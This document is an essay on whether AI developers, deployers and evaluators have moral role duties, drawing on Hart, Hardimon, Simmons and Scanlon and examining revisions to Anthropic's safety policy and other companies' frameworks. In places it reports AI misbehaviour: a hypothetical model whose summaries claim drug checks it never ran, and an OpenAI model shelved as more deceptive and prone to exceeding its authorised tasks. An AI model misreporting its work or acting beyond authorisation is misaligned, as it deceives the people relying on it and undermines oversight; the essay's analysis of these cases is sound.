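# Role duties of AI developers, deployers and evaluators, and whether they give reasons beyond self-interest

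## What is a role duty, and which roles are there in AI development?

A role duty is a moral requirement that someone has because of a role they hold, and the role's purpose determines what the duty requires. Doctors, ship's captains and auditors are familiar examples of people with such duties. Companies that build, use or test artificial intelligence (AI) systems also speak of their responsibilities, but it is an open question whether these resemble a doctor's duties or are policies that a company is free to drop. Three roles matter most. A developer is the company that trains an AI model and decides on its release. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. An evaluator is a person or body that tests an AI system, or a developer's safety practices, and reports the result.

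Suppose a developer plans to release a new model in nine days. One of its first customers, a hospital, intends to use the model to summarise patients' records and flag dangerous drug combinations. Late in testing, the developer's staff find that in about one simulated case in fifty, the model's summary includes a prescription check that the model never ran. They cannot yet tell whether the fault will appear with real records. An outside evaluator, under contract to test the model for other hazards, notices traces of the same fault in its logs. The hospital has signed its contract and told its board about the project, but it has not heard about the fault. The developer must decide whether to release, delay or warn. The evaluator must decide whether to report a fault its client never asked about, and the hospital must decide how hard to question a supplier whose product it wants.

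### Four senses of responsibility

All three organisations could say they are responsible for the patients' safety, and each could mean something different. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart separated the meanings in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Deborah Johnson retells in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. This is role-responsibility, the duties that come with a post. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. This is causal responsibility, which storms can have as well as people. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he could understand and control what he did, and Hart called this capacity-responsibility. The courts held him responsible for his negligence and for the loss of life, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible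 for the deaths. These are legal and moral liability-responsibility.

Hart used the word "role" loosely. Karin Boxer, in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*, recounts his example of two friends on a mountaineering trip who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. Each then has a role-responsibility, though neither holds an office. A soldier ordered by his officer to pick up a piece of litter has a duty to do it, but nobody would call it one of his responsibilities. Hart tentatively suggested that the word "responsibility" suits fairly complex duties that need care over a long period. Keeping a model safe for the people who depend on it is a duty of that sort, but running a single test is not.

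Writers on AI have kept most of Hart's list, with some changes. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) leave out capacity because they assume human beings have it. They split moral responsibility into attributability (being the author of what happened) and accountability (being open to blame or other moral sanction for it). They also divide role-responsibility into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, because in their view an AI system can have tasks but not duties. Of these three, only moral duties are role duties in the strict sense.

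The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI (2023), summarised in a later version of *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), also omits capacity but adds virtue, meaning how trustworthy a person or organisation is. Hart had discussed a similar idea, describing a responsible person as one who takes their duties seriously, and treated it as part of role-responsibility. Boxer objects that it is a separate sense of responsibility, since people must have duties before they can be responsible or irresponsible about them. A company that advertises "responsible AI" is describing its attitude to its duties without saying what they are.

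### Duties before the event, blame after it

No patient has been harmed in the nine days before release, so nobody is liable or to blame for an injury. The developer, the evaluator and the hospital still have things they ought to do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, call this prospective responsibility. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against harm during an operation, because of their roles. Retrospective responsibility concerns what has already happened. Baum and colleagues adopt the philosopher R.A. Duff's principle that what people must answer for depends on what they had a duty to guard against beforehand.

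A person can be answerable for a harm without deserving blame for it. On Baum and colleagues' account, a person who sets the terms on which an AI agent operates owes an explanation of those terms when the agent causes harm, whether or not she was at fault. Johnson gives three typical conditions for blame: the person could understand and control their behaviour, they did something they were not supposed to do, and this caused the harm. Her example is a night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door and so lets a burglar in.

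Knowing who has a duty is therefore not enough to know who is guilty. Porter and colleagues criticise a UNESCO recommendation that ethical responsibility and liability for an AI system's decisions should "always" rest with people according to their role. They object to "always" because a system can behave unexpectedly and do harm even when every role-holder has acted properly. Conversely, an evaluator that hides the drug-checking fault has failed in its duty even if the developer happens to repair the fault before any patient suffers.

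### Hardimon's definition

Michael Hardimon's *Role Obligations* (1994) is the usual starting point for discussing role duties. Hardimon defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that "attaches to an institutional role", takes its content from the role's function, and has a "normative force" that "flows from the role".

Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, assumes that a moral obligation must be compatible with respecting everyone's life as equally valuable, including that of the person who has the obligation. Such an obligation outweighs many other kinds of reason, though not always all of them, and at least some other people can seriously criticize a person who neglects it. Institutions can claim that people have obligations that fail this test, so a job description doesn't prove that someone has a moral duty.

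Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, reports that Hardimon's examples of institutional roles include citizen, sister and bus driver. "AI developer" is less obviously a role of this sort and not just a line of business. Moreau defines an institution broadly enough to admit it, as a set of practices that puts people in publicly recognised positions and so makes certain relationships possible, with or without written rules. Whether people do recognise the position is partly a question of fact, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. It reports a late 2025 survey that asked 272 experts who was responsible for addressing 24 AI risks. On nearly all of the risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5 out of 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies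 scored about as high, while members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3. The experts plainly expect something of developers, but the survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a high score may mean only that developers contribute to the risks or can reduce them.

The function of a role determines what its holder must do. Moreau observes that some duties are so central to that function that a person cannot disown them and keep the role. An officer who ignores the safety of his soldiers, for example, has stopped functioning as their commander. A hospital has a duty to find out whether a drug-checking tool works because it exists to treat patients. An evaluator's function is presumably to give a true account of a system to people who will rely on it. The developer's duties are harder to determine because its function can be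 described in different ways. If its function is to sell capable software, a fault in the tool is a quality problem to weigh against the release date, but if it is to bring a powerful technology into use without injuring people, the fault is a reason to stop.

Companies also assign functions to the roles inside them, and some of those functions may be bad. Collins (2023), in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, argues that when the function an organisation gives a role conflicts with the function the role ought to have, the person in the role should follow the function it ought to have, and that doing so is still acting on considerations that belong to the role. On that view, a release manager whose written task is to ship on time could have a role duty to delay the release.

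Hardimon's claim that the force of the duty comes from the role is more contentious. He was arguing against what he called the standard view, which holds that people acquire the duties of a job by signing on for it, and that duties nobody signed on for are suspect. Simmons replies that a better-stated version of the standard view is true. Why a role should bind anyone is a large question, but an example of Moreau's shows what kind of duty Hardimon's claim excludes. If a fire starts in a library, a reader must help others get out if she can do so without serious injury. One of them may be her student, but she would owe a stranger the same help, so the force of the duty doesn't come from her role, even if the role is the occasion for it.

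The duty to warn the hospital might bind anyone who learns of the fault, a cleaner as much as the chief executive. A duty to look for the fault is much harder to explain without mentioning a role.

### Other requirements that resemble role duties

One act can fall under several kinds of requirement at once, so people confuse them. The table compares role duties with four other kinds, using the case of the drug-checking fault.

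| Requirement | Where it comes from | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role duty | The function of a role that someone holds | No holder alone; it shifts as the practice around the role shifts | The hospital must find out whether the tool is safe for its patients |
| General duty | Being one person among others | Nobody | Anyone who learns of a danger to patients must pass on a warning, if they easily can |
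| Contract | An agreement | The parties, by agreeing | The evaluator owes the developer a report by a set date |
| Legal duty | Statutes and court decisions | Legislatures and courts | The hospital must keep patients' data as privacy law requires |
| Company policy | The company's own decision | The company | The developer runs the tests that its policy lists |

Porter and colleagues note that contracts create duties only between the parties, with very limited exceptions, so the hospital's patients get little from the evaluator's contract with the developer. Legal duties and role duties overlap only partly. Moreau points out that parents owe their children more than the law demands, and that some legal duties reflect only an authority's decision about who can do something most efficiently. A company safety policy sets out how a developer will manage risk, and the developer can amend it on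 its own. Such a policy may describe a role duty accurately, but amending the policy need not change the duty.

### Prudential and moral reasons

The developer has a prudential reason to delay release, meaning one based on its own interests, because it may face a lawsuit if the fault reaches the hospital. It also has a moral reason, which holds whether or not acting on it serves those interests. Patients could take harmful combinations of drugs, and that counts against release even if nobody would ever trace the harm to the model.

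Role duties and self-interest often favor the same action, and practical guidance tends not to separate them. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025) is advice to American hospitals from the Joint Commission, which accredits them, and the Coalition for Health AI, which works on standards for medical AI. It recommends monitoring AI tools because hospitals can then improve care and safeguard patients' privacy, and also because they can keep consumers' confidence and protect themselves from risk. A hospital can follow this advice without asking which of these reasons it is acting on. An evaluator that expects to lose a developer as a client if it reports a fault may have to ask, because its duty and its self-interest then conflict.

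### Developers, deployers and evaluators

Developers, deployers and evaluators control different things. A developer selects the training data, designs the model and shapes its behaviour through feedback, a stage that *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) compares to a child's upbringing and schooling. It also decides whether to release the model. That power may matter more than technical skill, since Peter Cane, writing about public institutions, grounds role responsibility in authority and power rather than physical or mental capacity. Developers need not be technology firms. The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) counts universities and national health systems among those that can train general-purpose models.

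According to WHO, deployers include health ministries, hospitals, drug companies and individual clinicians. They choose the setting where a model operates, and WHO expects risks to appear there even after careful development, because models are unpredictable and people use them in ways their makers did not foresee. It advises deployers to keep models out of unsuitable settings and to warn people about known errors. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI also want hospitals to ask the vendor before purchase how it tested the tool, how it evaluated bias, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own setting. After installation, they want hospitals to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with paperwork. The questions to the vendor might reveal the drug-checking fault if the developer answers them candidly.

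WHO places a provider between the developer and the deployer. This is a third party that adapts a developer's model and markets a product based on it. The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" more broadly, for anyone who develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name.

An evaluator controls what it looks for and what it reports, but not the model's training or use. WHO does not list evaluators as a separate role in its chain of developers, providers and deployers, though it recommends that governments require independent audits after release and third-party audits of impact assessments.

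One organisation can hold several of these roles. A national health system might train a model, adapt it and offer it directly to patients. A developer that tests its own model does an evaluator's work, and so does a hospital that tests a tool on its own records. An organisation with two roles has the duties of both, and these can conflict, for example when the team that must report a fault works under a manager who wants the model released.

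When different organisations hold the roles, duties can go unmet. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, lists three ways this happens: nobody assigns a responsibility, more than one party has it, or nobody communicates it. The developer, the evaluator and the hospital's managers might each assume that one of the others will tell the doctors about the fault. Baum and colleagues hold that the provider's duty to ship a system that people can oversee and the deployer's duty to assign a competent overseer have separate grounds. If they are right, the hospital's diligence would not excuse the developer's neglect, or vice versa.

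The case leaves three questions open. The first is how a role duty differs from a policy. If the developer's safety policy calls for a delay and the developer amends the policy, does it still have a duty to wait? The second is whether the duty binds regardless of self-interest, so that the developer has reason to wait even if it would lose the hospital's business by waiting and nobody would discover the fault. The third is how law, ethics and professional practice specify such duties, including how much testing is enough, who must be told about a bad result, and whether the duty falls on the company or its staff.

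## How does a role duty differ from a company's own safety policy?

The developer in the hospital case could delete the line in its safety policy that called for a delay. It would then still have a duty to wait only if something besides the policy required it. Five questions help to settle whether a requirement depends only on the policy: who writes it and can amend it, who the holder owes it to, who can release the holder from it, whether it still applies after a change of management, and whether everyone in the role has it.

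### Five tests

A company's managers and board can change its safety policy without asking anyone outside the company, but a person in a role cannot change its duties alone. A ship's captain, for example, did not write the duty to look after passengers and cannot cancel it. People in a role do sometimes write rules for themselves, as doctors do through their associations, but no single doctor can change the code.

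A ship's captain owes his duty of care to the people on board. If he neglects them, they can complain that he has wronged them. They can also sometimes waive what he owes them, as a patient who refuses an operation releases the surgeon from performing it. The shipping line pays the captain's wages but cannot release him from caring for passengers. A company safety policy need not give anyone such a claim, and the company can release itself from a requirement it finds too burdensome.

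When a captain retires, the next captain takes on the same duty, whereas a company's new managers can change the safety policy they inherit. The duty also applies to every captain, including one whose employer has never published anything about safety, while a policy applies only to the company that adopted it.

So if the developer has a role duty to look for faults like the one in the drug-checking tool, a rival selling a similar tool has the same duty, and a new chief executive inherits it. Neither follows if the developer has only a policy.

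The tests show where a requirement comes from, but not whether the required act is obligatory on some other ground. There are also mixed cases. Some laws now require large developers to publish a safety framework but leave much of its content to the company.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the American company that trains the Claude models, was the first developer to publish a policy of this kind, which it called a Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the policy required the company to have stricter safeguards in place. Anthropic numbered each set of safeguards as an AI Safety Level (ASL). It committed to pause training or delay deployment if its ability to build models outran its ability to meet the matching level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version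 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Version 2, of October 2024, kept that commitment but loosened some of the surrounding requirements. Anthropic disclosed at the time that it had fallen short of the letter of the first version in a few instances, all of which it thought posed minimal risk. For example, one round of testing finished three days after its three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months because the company had found that short deadlines led to rushed tests. That may be a sound reason, but an auditor who files late has no power to change the deadline.

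A footnote in version 2 allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The stated reason was that Anthropic would be adding little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic then made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the threats in question did not warrant it.

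The large change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* separated what the company planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its main reason was that a developer that paused alone might leave the world less safe. It described the previous policy as requiring acceptable risk levels regardless of what other developers did. That description makes version 2 sound stricter than it was, because its footnote already made an allowance for careless competitors.

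Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. Some of the amendments tightened it. Version 3.2 let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required the company to say so when it cut material from a published risk report, but it also reduced the number of staff entitled to the full text, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

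Anthropic can change its safety policy without the agreement of anyone outside the company. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders need not see a change before it applies, and Version 3.0 took effect on the day the company announced it. The company must also log the differences between versions. In line with this, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes since the previous report.

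Being consulted also doesn't let the Trust veto changes to the policy, and its wider power is limited. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which will run the company only once enough founders have left. A future board could keep, strengthen or repeal the policy.

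### Plans, goals, recommendations and commitments

Version 3.4 contains several kinds of statement, and only some of them are promises by Anthropic. The wording makes it fairly clear which kind each statement is.

| Kind of statement | Example | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Company plan | Maintain or improve its current protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons | It expects to do this whatever other companies do, though details may change and it gives no guarantee of the result |
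| Roadmap goal | Complete ambitious research projects on information security | It will grade its progress in public; the goal is not a "hard commitment" |
| Industry-wide recommendation | Show that even insiders with the fullest access could not use the most advanced models to cause a catastrophe | It will advocate this and use it as a guide, but does not commit to doing it alone |
| Competitor-contingent commitment | Delay development when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model | It must delay as needed to contain the risk, for as long as it believes the lead is significant |
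| Procedural commitment | Publish a risk report every three to six months | It will do this regardless of competitors, unless it amends the policy |

Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors cover three scenarios. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and will delay until it has that argument or loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument themselves, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay. The company warns that it will often not know enough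 to tell whether a scenario applies.

The procedural commitments are the firmest part of the document. Anthropic must investigate staff reports that it has broken the policy, protect the people who make them, and commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. That review covers procedure, not outcomes, so Anthropic could release a dangerous model and still pass if it had first written and circulated the required reports.

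A company may still meet a goal that its policy words weakly. One Roadmap goal was to build an internal method that would match paid outsiders at finding ways around the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this in October 2026, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of its paid programmes between April and September. However, Anthropic set the goal and judged its own success. It could also have changed the goal instead, although the policy asks it to try not to lower a goal merely because the company cannot reach it.

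### The threshold of November 2026

The most demanding threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.0, a model met this threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 to clarify that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and reworded it again in July.

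Under the July wording, the company can meet the threshold in two ways. It can have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress, when automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, the overall improvement is ninefold. At twice the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold improvement. The July revision also excluded the case in which progress is steady or slowing but would be far slower without AI.

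Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) compared successive drafts of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus. The first, dated 26 October, warned that the company might notice an acceleration only after it had occurred. On 2 November the company added that this had already happened. On 10 November it disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In a 9 November document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that the model itself did not meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had already called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

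Under the 2023 approach, a developer that passed a threshold without the matching safeguards had to stop. Version 3.4 does not require a pause at this threshold. Once it is met, Anthropic plans to carry out its security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and improve its attempts to break its own safeguards. It also plans to keep central records of all critical development work, search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and report on all of these measures, subject to outside review. It recommends much stronger measures for the industry, including security against well-resourced attackers. In the prospectus, the company wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further.

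The commitment to delay when in the lead probably did not apply. It applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom be far enough ahead for it to apply.

Three weeks later Anthropic did slow down. In his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable but that developers should "slow down enough to navigate it safely." *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models against theft and improve alignment. It would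 also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve later ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) thought a waiting period of 14 days per model generation absurdly short. He calculated that if six more generations come before the point where nobody can stop the models, the waits add up to 84 days. Amodei had proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days per model, but Häggström objected that Amodei would not adopt it unless his competitors did too.

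The policy did not require these steps. Anthropic had added a sentence in April 2026 clarifying that it could still pause even where the policy did not call for it. The delay is therefore evidence of what the company's leaders were willing to do that month, but an outsider can learn little from it about what the policy would make them do against their will.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy because people outside the company had relied on the earlier commitment. They did not deny that Anthropic could edit its own policy. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change.

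There is good evidence that Anthropic wanted others to act on what it had published. When it announced version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the original would lead competitors to adopt similar policies and eventually inform legislation. It counted as successes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had produced comparable frameworks within months and that governments had begun to require such frameworks. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks new hires to tell the firms they turned down which practice it was. He doesn't name the scaling policy, but anyone who turned down another job because of such a practice has relied on it in a way the company invited.

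Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company had said it would revise the policy, and that in version 3.4 it repeats that it "always intended" the policy as a "living document." They can also point out that it made the change before any model had reached the levels at which the old requirements would have been hardest to meet. The company explained that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It chose not to define those safeguards so loosely that compliance would be easy, saying this would go against the spirit of the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that being honest about constraints was better, on balance, than keeping commitments that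 a company would not follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

I would put less weight on the living-document clause than its defenders need. 

A right to revise plainly covers changes to test intervals and definitions. If it also lets Anthropic revise the condition that it will not train a dangerous model without safeguards, the 2023 commitment ruled out nothing, and it is hard to see why Anthropic called it a commitment. At least one reason for the change was not new, since Anthropic acknowledges it knew from the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and had hoped that governments would help by then.

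The philosopher T.M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) distinguishes assuring someone that you will do something from merely leading them to expect it. On his account, someone who deliberately assures another person that she will do something, knowing that he wants the assurance, must do it unless he releases her or she has a special justification. Someone who only creates expectations owes less. She must take care not to mislead others and, if she is going to disappoint them, take reasonable steps to prevent losses, such as warning them in time.

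Anthropic's statement falls somewhere between the two. Readers knew the document could change, so they had no unqualified assurance, but they had little reason to think its central condition was open to change. The company owed them at least an explanation and fair warning. It explained the change at length but gave poorer warning, because the new text applied immediately, although the most important thresholds had not yet been reached.

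A policy can therefore become binding, at least partly as a promise, when a company invites people to rely on it. It is unclear who could release the company from that promise. On Scanlon's account, the person who received the assurance has that power, but the public cannot meet to consent. Company leaders do sometimes speak as though they owe the public something. In the foreword to Anthropic's public benefit report (2026), co-founder Daniela Amodei wrote that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work."

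Even a binding promise would not be a role duty, because it would bind only the developers that made it. But if most developers made the same promise, and hospitals and governments came to expect it of any developer, the practice around the role would have changed, and the role's duties might change too.

### Other developers' policies, and policies that cost something

The policies of Anthropic's two main competitors only weakly support the idea of a shared practice. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal safety group reviews proposed changes and the company's leadership decides on them. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall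 danger, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. The company expected the framework to evolve and said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

All three companies kept control of their own policies and made some allowance for competitors. OpenAI set the most conditions on using that allowance, but it would judge for itself whether it had met them.

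A company can nevertheless lose something by following such a policy. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks its users had authorised. OpenAI applied its own standard to a nearly finished product and gave up a launch, which is hard to reconcile with the view that company standards are only publicity.

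OpenAI had a prudential reason as well as a moral one to hold back its model, because customers do not want a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions. Self-interest could also explain Anthropic's delay. Amodei called six weeks a substantial sacrifice in such a close race, but according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Many things affect a share price in one day, and the rise does not show why Anthropic acted. A clearer test would be a case in which a company lost money by keeping to a policy that it could have amended with little objection.

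### How well companies keep their pledges

Individual cases can be cherry-picked, so studies that score many companies against the same list are useful. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that companies made to the US government from July 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was little more than half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% there, and 11 scored zero. Because the study counted only public evidence, a company that kept its good security measures secret would also score zero, so the low average is stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security.

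At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They made this pledge to governments, so a company cannot release itself from it by amending its own policy. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, so a company can raise its thresholds and accept more risk while technically keeping the pledge.

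*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52%. These scores measure the quality of the documents and don't show how often companies follow them, so a company with a low score may still follow its framework fully.

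The AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, covers conduct more broadly. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. No company scored above a D on preparing for existential risks from its own future systems. The experts applied their own view of good practice, so a poor grade can mean that a company promised too little or that it broke its promises.

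## What could make a role's duties morally binding?

An expert who criticises an AI company for promising too little must think it owes something it never promised. If the company owes this because it is a developer, the role must either have moral force of its own or get it from something else. Philosophers have traced that force to the role-holder's consent, fairness to others who follow the rules, what the role-holder would accept on reflection, the institution's purpose, and society's need for institutions of some kind. A. John Simmons has posed a challenge that all five accounts have to meet.

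### Simmons's challenge

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, uses "positional duty" for whatever a scheme requires of the people who hold positions in it. The president of the United States has positional duties, and so do the manager of the Yankees baseball team and the dishwasher at a diner. The Spanish Inquisitors and the leaders of the Gestapo had them in the same sense. The manager has to hand in the lineup card and the Gestapo leader had to help exterminate the Jews, and Simmons holds that each act relates to its job in the same way. He concludes that having a positional duty is "a morally neutral fact," so if someone morally ought to do what his job requires, the reason must lie outside the job.

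Two cases seem to count against this. People feel moral outrage at a president who neglects his office, and at an army medic who leaves a tent full of wounded patients to spend the afternoon in a Saigon bar. Simmons considers how each case would change if the person had been forced into the role. If Congress could make anyone president and forced the job on you, and you failed at it out of weariness and confusion, you would not be blameworthy in the way an ordinary president is, because he took the job freely and knew what it involved. A conscripted medic would still do wrong by leaving, but only because anyone who can help people in such need must do so, and his training makes him better able to help. Simmons thinks that in every apparent counterexample, the person either undertook the duties or would have had them without the role.

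He grants that some obligations presuppose roles, since nobody can promise to serve on a jury in a country without juries. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Michael Stocker. Smith cannot have an obligation to cure Jones of typhoid unless Jones has typhoid, but the disease matters morally only because it makes people suffer and die. Similarly, the juror's promise binds him, while the jury system only makes that promise possible.

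Haskell Fain held that a soldier's duty to obey has at least some moral weight, even when his officer orders him to shoot unarmed civilians. Simmons answers with the case of an American civilian whom the British navy seized in the eighteenth century and forced to serve. The man had all the positional duties of a British seaman, but Simmons finds it absurd to suppose that they morally constrained him at all.

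If Simmons is right, role duties can still be real. The medic must stay with his patients and the president must do his job. But nobody can infer a moral duty from a job description or an industry's usual practice alone. They have to find the promise, benefit or general duty behind it, which determines how much the role-holder must do and to whom she owes it. Hardimon would be wrong that the duty's force comes from the role. People would still have duties because of their roles, in the sense that the role explains how they came to make a promise or to be the person who could help.

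Some philosophers reject the demand for an outside source of obligation. *Moralism and Realism in Theorizing Social Norms* criticises the search for one principle behind every obligation to follow a social norm, from queueing to obeying the law, and argues that we can take most norms on their own terms. The criticism is fair against anyone who wants a single principle, but Simmons allows several. We also still need an answer to the Gestapo leader, who could ask us to take his organisation's norms on their own terms.

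### Consent and fair play

The argument from consent has two premises. A person who freely and knowingly agrees to do something ought to do it, and a person who freely takes on a role, knowing what it involves, agrees to perform its duties. This fits the contrast between the willing president and the unwilling one. It also fits the case of the Gestapo volunteer, who has no obligation to commit murder because, Simmons holds, nobody can acquire one by promising to.

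However, many of the role duties people take most seriously fall on those who never agreed to them. Sophia Moreau gives the examples of grown children with ageing parents, and of a host who finds a friend of a friend at the door. A defender of consent can reply that these duties either have another source, such as gratitude, or do not exist. Moreau thinks such duties are too central to ordinary moral life for anyone to credibly doubt them all. Even people who choose a job consent only to what they knew it involved, so they have agreed to very little if nobody has settled what the job involves.

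According to H.L.A. Hart's principle of fair play, when people run a joint enterprise under rules that limit their freedom, those who have benefited from their restraint owe them similar restraint, even if they never agreed to it. People in roles often benefit in this way. An auditor can charge for her signature because other auditors have been honest, so on this principle she owes it to them to be honest too.

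In Robert Nozick's counterexample to the principle, your 364 neighbours decide, without asking you, that each household will provide a day's entertainment over the neighbourhood's loudspeakers. After 138 days your turn comes. You have benefited from the broadcasts, but it seems clear that you don't owe anyone a day's work. *All Together Now*, a defence of the everyday view that roles bind people, replies that such cases show little about real institutions, because a rule's effect depends on the rules around it. A more direct reply restricts the principle to people who seek the benefit out. The principle would then exclude you, since you could not avoid hearing the loudspeakers, but still cover the auditor, who chose to trade on her profession's good name.

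Even the restricted principle explains only part of what the auditor owes. She owes fair play to the other auditors, so she wrongs them if she signs false accounts. Her duty to the investors who relied on her signature needs some other basis.

### Acceptance on reflection

Hardimon wanted to explain how roles that people did not choose could bind them, without claiming that every role does. His test is whether the holder would accept the role on reflection, which means stepping back from it and asking whether people ought to occupy it. Roughly, he argues that rules a person would endorse after such reflection have authority over her, and that someone who would accept a role would endorse its central duties. A daughter can therefore have a daughter's duties even though she never agreed to them.

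But a sincere Inquisitor might also accept his role on reflection. If his acceptance is enough to bind him, he has a duty to persecute heretics. If only correct acceptance counts, the goodness of the role seems to create the duty by itself, and Simmons can say that this goodness is an outside source.

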